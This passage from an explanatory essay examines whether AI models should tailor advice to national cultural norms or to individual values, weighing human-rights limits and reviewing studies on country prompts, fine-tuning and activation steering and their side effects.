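Even the best of these predictions leaves most individual variation unexplained. If a set of facts accounts for a share R² of the variation, the typical prediction error falls to √(1 − R²) of its size without them. At 28%, the highest share for country alone, the error is 85% of its original size. At 43%, with all the personal characteristics added, it is 76%. A developer who collected a user's age, income, religion and occupation would therefore take away much of the user's privacy for a modest improvement in accuracy.

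National averages can mislead even more when the people who ask for advice are not typical. Suppose 80% of adults in a city believe that the eldest child must stay near the parents. If 10% of them ask a chatbot about it, compared with 40% of those who disagree, half of the people asking will reject the majority view. These numbers are invented, but someone who fully accepts the local norm plausibly has less reason to ask.

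A user's name is a weak basis for guessing their values. In *Prompt and Prejudice*, Rajesh (2026) tested eight models against surveys from eight countries and found that users' names changed the answers, but less reliably than naming a country did. A model may therefore treat a Swede with a Nigerian name differently without representing her values more accurately.

Location is better evidence of a person's circumstances than of her values. Someone writing from Lagos probably faces Nigerian care costs, laws and travel times, whatever she believes about family duty. If she is just visiting, she can easily correct the model. A wrong assumption about her values is harder to notice, because it may affect only which option the model presents as sensible.

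### Whose norms should guide the answer?

Kharchenko and colleagues argue for following national norms. They write that advice can have lasting consequences, including disapproval from the user's community, if it conflicts with her own values or those of her society. The woman in Lagos, for example, will have to live with her relatives' reaction. Individualist advice is no more neutral than collectivist advice, so a single default for everyone would impose one culture's view of family on the rest.

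But a national norm is the view of a majority, and a user may be asking because she disagrees with it. In the WVS data, only 23% of people in Tajikistan said that a man is never justified in beating his wife, compared with 91% of New Zealanders. A model that matched Tajik opinion would tell a beaten wife that her husband may have been right. A model could instead warn her how relatives and police are likely to react, without endorsing the norm.

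Such cases are the main reason for holding a model to one set of commitments everywhere, such as respect for human rights. The woman who asks about violence should get the same basic answer in Dushanbe and Auckland. Documents like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights also have wider support than a list of principles written by one company.

Human rights, however, leave many everyday choices open. The Universal Declaration does not settle whether to take a job far from one's parents, so a developer who relied on it would need another basis for an answer. The choice of document can also matter, because the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights includes a duty to maintain one's parents in case of need. Sending money home might fulfil that duty, but an answer that treated supporting one's parents as a matter of preference would overlook it.

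Presenting several views avoids choosing one norm for the user. The model could explain why some people would put the parents first, why others would take the job, and which arrangements might satisfy both. Pourdavood found that most of Claude's replies already presented several views but leaned towards one. A developer could remove the lean, but the model would still have to select the views, and it could still favour one by describing it more sympathetically. A list of views can also be unhelpful to someone who has already heard them all from her family and wants help deciding. Presenting both sides would be a serious fault if the question were about wife-beating.

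A model can also ask the person. It might ask the woman in Lagos how much care her parents need, whether anyone else can provide it, and which decision she would regret more. In the survey simulation by Abels and colleagues, nationality added little once a model had a description of the person's values. This suggests that a few facts about what someone values can replace much of the guessing based on their country, though the study did not test advice.

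People's answers about what they value can reflect the pressure they are under. Someone who has heard since childhood that a good daughter stays with her family may say that she values staying, and a model that bases its advice on that answer will present her family's view as her own. Answering questions also takes time, and answers about religion or sexuality could put a user at risk if others saw them.

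*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) offers data that could help test this approach. Its participants answered 21 of Schwartz's value questions and 24 of Hofstede's twice, once for themselves and once for most people in their culture. They also described both sets of values in their own words. Researchers could use the answers to find people whose values differ from what they see as their culture's norm, then check whether a model follows the person's values or the norm when given both.

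A model can use these approaches in different parts of one answer. It could give the woman in Lagos facts about Nigeria, describe fairly how her relatives might react, and ask what she wants before recommending anything. If her relatives threatened violence to make her stay, the model could oppose that without considering what most Nigerians think. A developer would still have to decide when human rights override a cultural norm, which is most difficult when the user herself accepts the norm.

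### Does cultural fit cost human rights?

Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, tested whether models that are less Western in their values also violate human rights more often. Five models, all now old, answered WVS questions. Three models then judged, by majority vote, whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration or of three regional documents. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 resembled WEIRD countries most, and Qwen and BLOOM least. The table shows the share of answers with a violation.

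| Model | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian declaration | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama 3 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that reducing Western bias raises the risk of discriminatory answers. BLOOM's and Qwen's answers violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights 2 to 4 percentage points more often than GPT-4's. Some answers were plainly objectionable, such as Llama 3 and BLOOM agreeing that a man who cannot father children is not a real man.

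The figures are weak evidence of a general trade-off. Under the Universal Declaration, GPT-3.5 and Qwen perform about equally, and Llama 3 does worse than Qwen, which is less Western. The pattern reverses under the Southeast Asian declaration, where the three more Western models average 15.3% and the other two about 14%. GPT-4 has the fewest violations under every document, which could simply mean that it was the most capable model or had the most safety training.

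The judging was also imperfect. GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM judged all the answers, including their own. They matched the final human judgement in 91% of 150 checked cases, but they counted some factual claims as violations. In one case, a model answered that the authorities fairly often prevent opposition candidates from running. This was counted as a violation of political rights, although the answer only reported one.

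The conflict between cultural fit and rights is therefore clearer on particular questions than in the totals. A model that matched national opinion on family dinners or punctuality would put nobody's rights at risk, but matching national opinion on violence against wives would do so in some countries. Developers can allow cultural variation on the first kind of question and refuse it on the second, without setting one overall balance between diversity and rights.

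### Country prompts and fine-tuning

Developers have three main methods for changing a model's values: instructions in the prompt, further training, and changes to the model's internal calculations while it answers. Researchers usually judge all three by how closely the model then matches a nation or demographic group. A successful method therefore makes the model better represent the group's average or spread of opinion, but the model may not give better advice to any one member.

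A country prompt takes the least effort of the methods, and users can write one themselves. The gains are modest, as in the tests by Wedgwood and colleagues, and Rajesh found that they varied greatly between countries and models. A prompt can also bring a model closer to a country overall but move it in the wrong direction on one axis of the cultural map.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it on further examples. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, researchers asked two models to rate how important God is in a person's life, from 1 to 10. Each model gave 100 answers for each of 63 types of people from China, Slovakia and the United States, described by sex, age and education. The researchers measured misfit as the average distance the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match those of real people, divided by the maximum distance of 9.

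They then selected the five types that each model represented worst. All five were American for Bielik, a Polish model, and Chinese for Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model. The training examples gave each type's most common answers to other survey questions, but left out everything about religion. Training took less than 15 minutes per model. The table shows the average change in misfit, so negative figures are improvements.

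| People represented | Bielik, trained on American answers | Qwen, trained on Chinese answers |
|---|---|---|
| The five selected types | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other Americans | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Other Chinese people | +50.2% | +27.6% |
| Slovaks | −10.4% | +1.6% |

Before training, the five types of people Bielik did worst on were all American. It improved for all five, even though the training included no religious questions. But the training raised its answers about God for nearly everyone, which helped with Slovaks, whose religiosity is close to that of Americans, and hurt with the much more secular Chinese. After training, the five worst types were all older Chinese people.

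Before training, Bielik had represented Chinese people better than the other two groups. Even after the 50% increase, from 0.17 to about 0.25, the average misfit for Chinese people was below the 0.29 that Americans had before training. An overall average would have hidden this harm, because the gains for Slovaks partly offset the losses for Chinese people.

After fine-tuning, Qwen got worse at answering for the groups the researchers were trying to help. Its smaller size may be one reason, but the two models also differed in their earlier training and in how wrong they were at the start. Since the study measured success on a single question, it can't show whether fine-tuning would have improved or worsened answers for these groups on family, trust or politics. Training on the most common answer also teaches a model nothing about the minority who answer differently.

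### Steering a model's internal activations

Activation steering leaves the model's stored parameters unchanged. While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* applied the method to three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families:

1. The researchers wrote everyday dilemmas with two possible choices, one for each end of an axis of the cultural map. In one, a company considers replacing religious holidays with holidays that employees choose themselves.
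2. They ran each dilemma through the model with each choice and subtracted one set of activations from the other.
3. They averaged these differences over many dilemmas to get a direction, *v*, that should represent, for example, more secular values.
4. When the model answered new dilemmas, they added a multiple of that direction to the activations *h* in four of its layers:

new activations = *h* + α*v*

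α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model in the opposite direction. Increasing α beyond about 0.5 or 0.6 had no further effect.

The researchers tried to move three models towards the survey positions of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. Combining steering with a detailed country profile in the prompt brought all three closer, on average, than either method alone. However, the profile was based on the country's survey answers, and the researchers chose α to bring the model as close as possible to the country's known position. The result therefore shows that they could move a model towards a known target, but it does not show that the model had learned how Danes and Mexicans differ.

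Steering the models along one axis also moved them along the other. For every unit of intended movement, steering alone produced 0.72 to 0.81 units of unintended movement. Making a model more secular would therefore also change its answers about trust, homosexuality and political participation. Adding the country profile reduced the unintended movement to between 0.53 and 0.74 units.

Part of this link exists among people, since the two axes correlate at 0.47 across countries in the survey data. But that correlation still leaves many countries high on one and only moderate on the other, and it is difficult to steer a model to that combination.

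The combined method also made the models somewhat less accurate on a general-knowledge test. Depending on the version, Gemma's score fell from 60.8% to 53.6% or 53.0%, Qwen's by 3 to 3.4 points, and Llama's by less than 2. Gemma lost 4.6 points from the country profile alone, so a prompt that changes a model's values can also affect its knowledge. In the opening example, a model might adopt a more Nigerian view of family duty but become less reliable about visas and the price of care, which are the most useful part of the answer.
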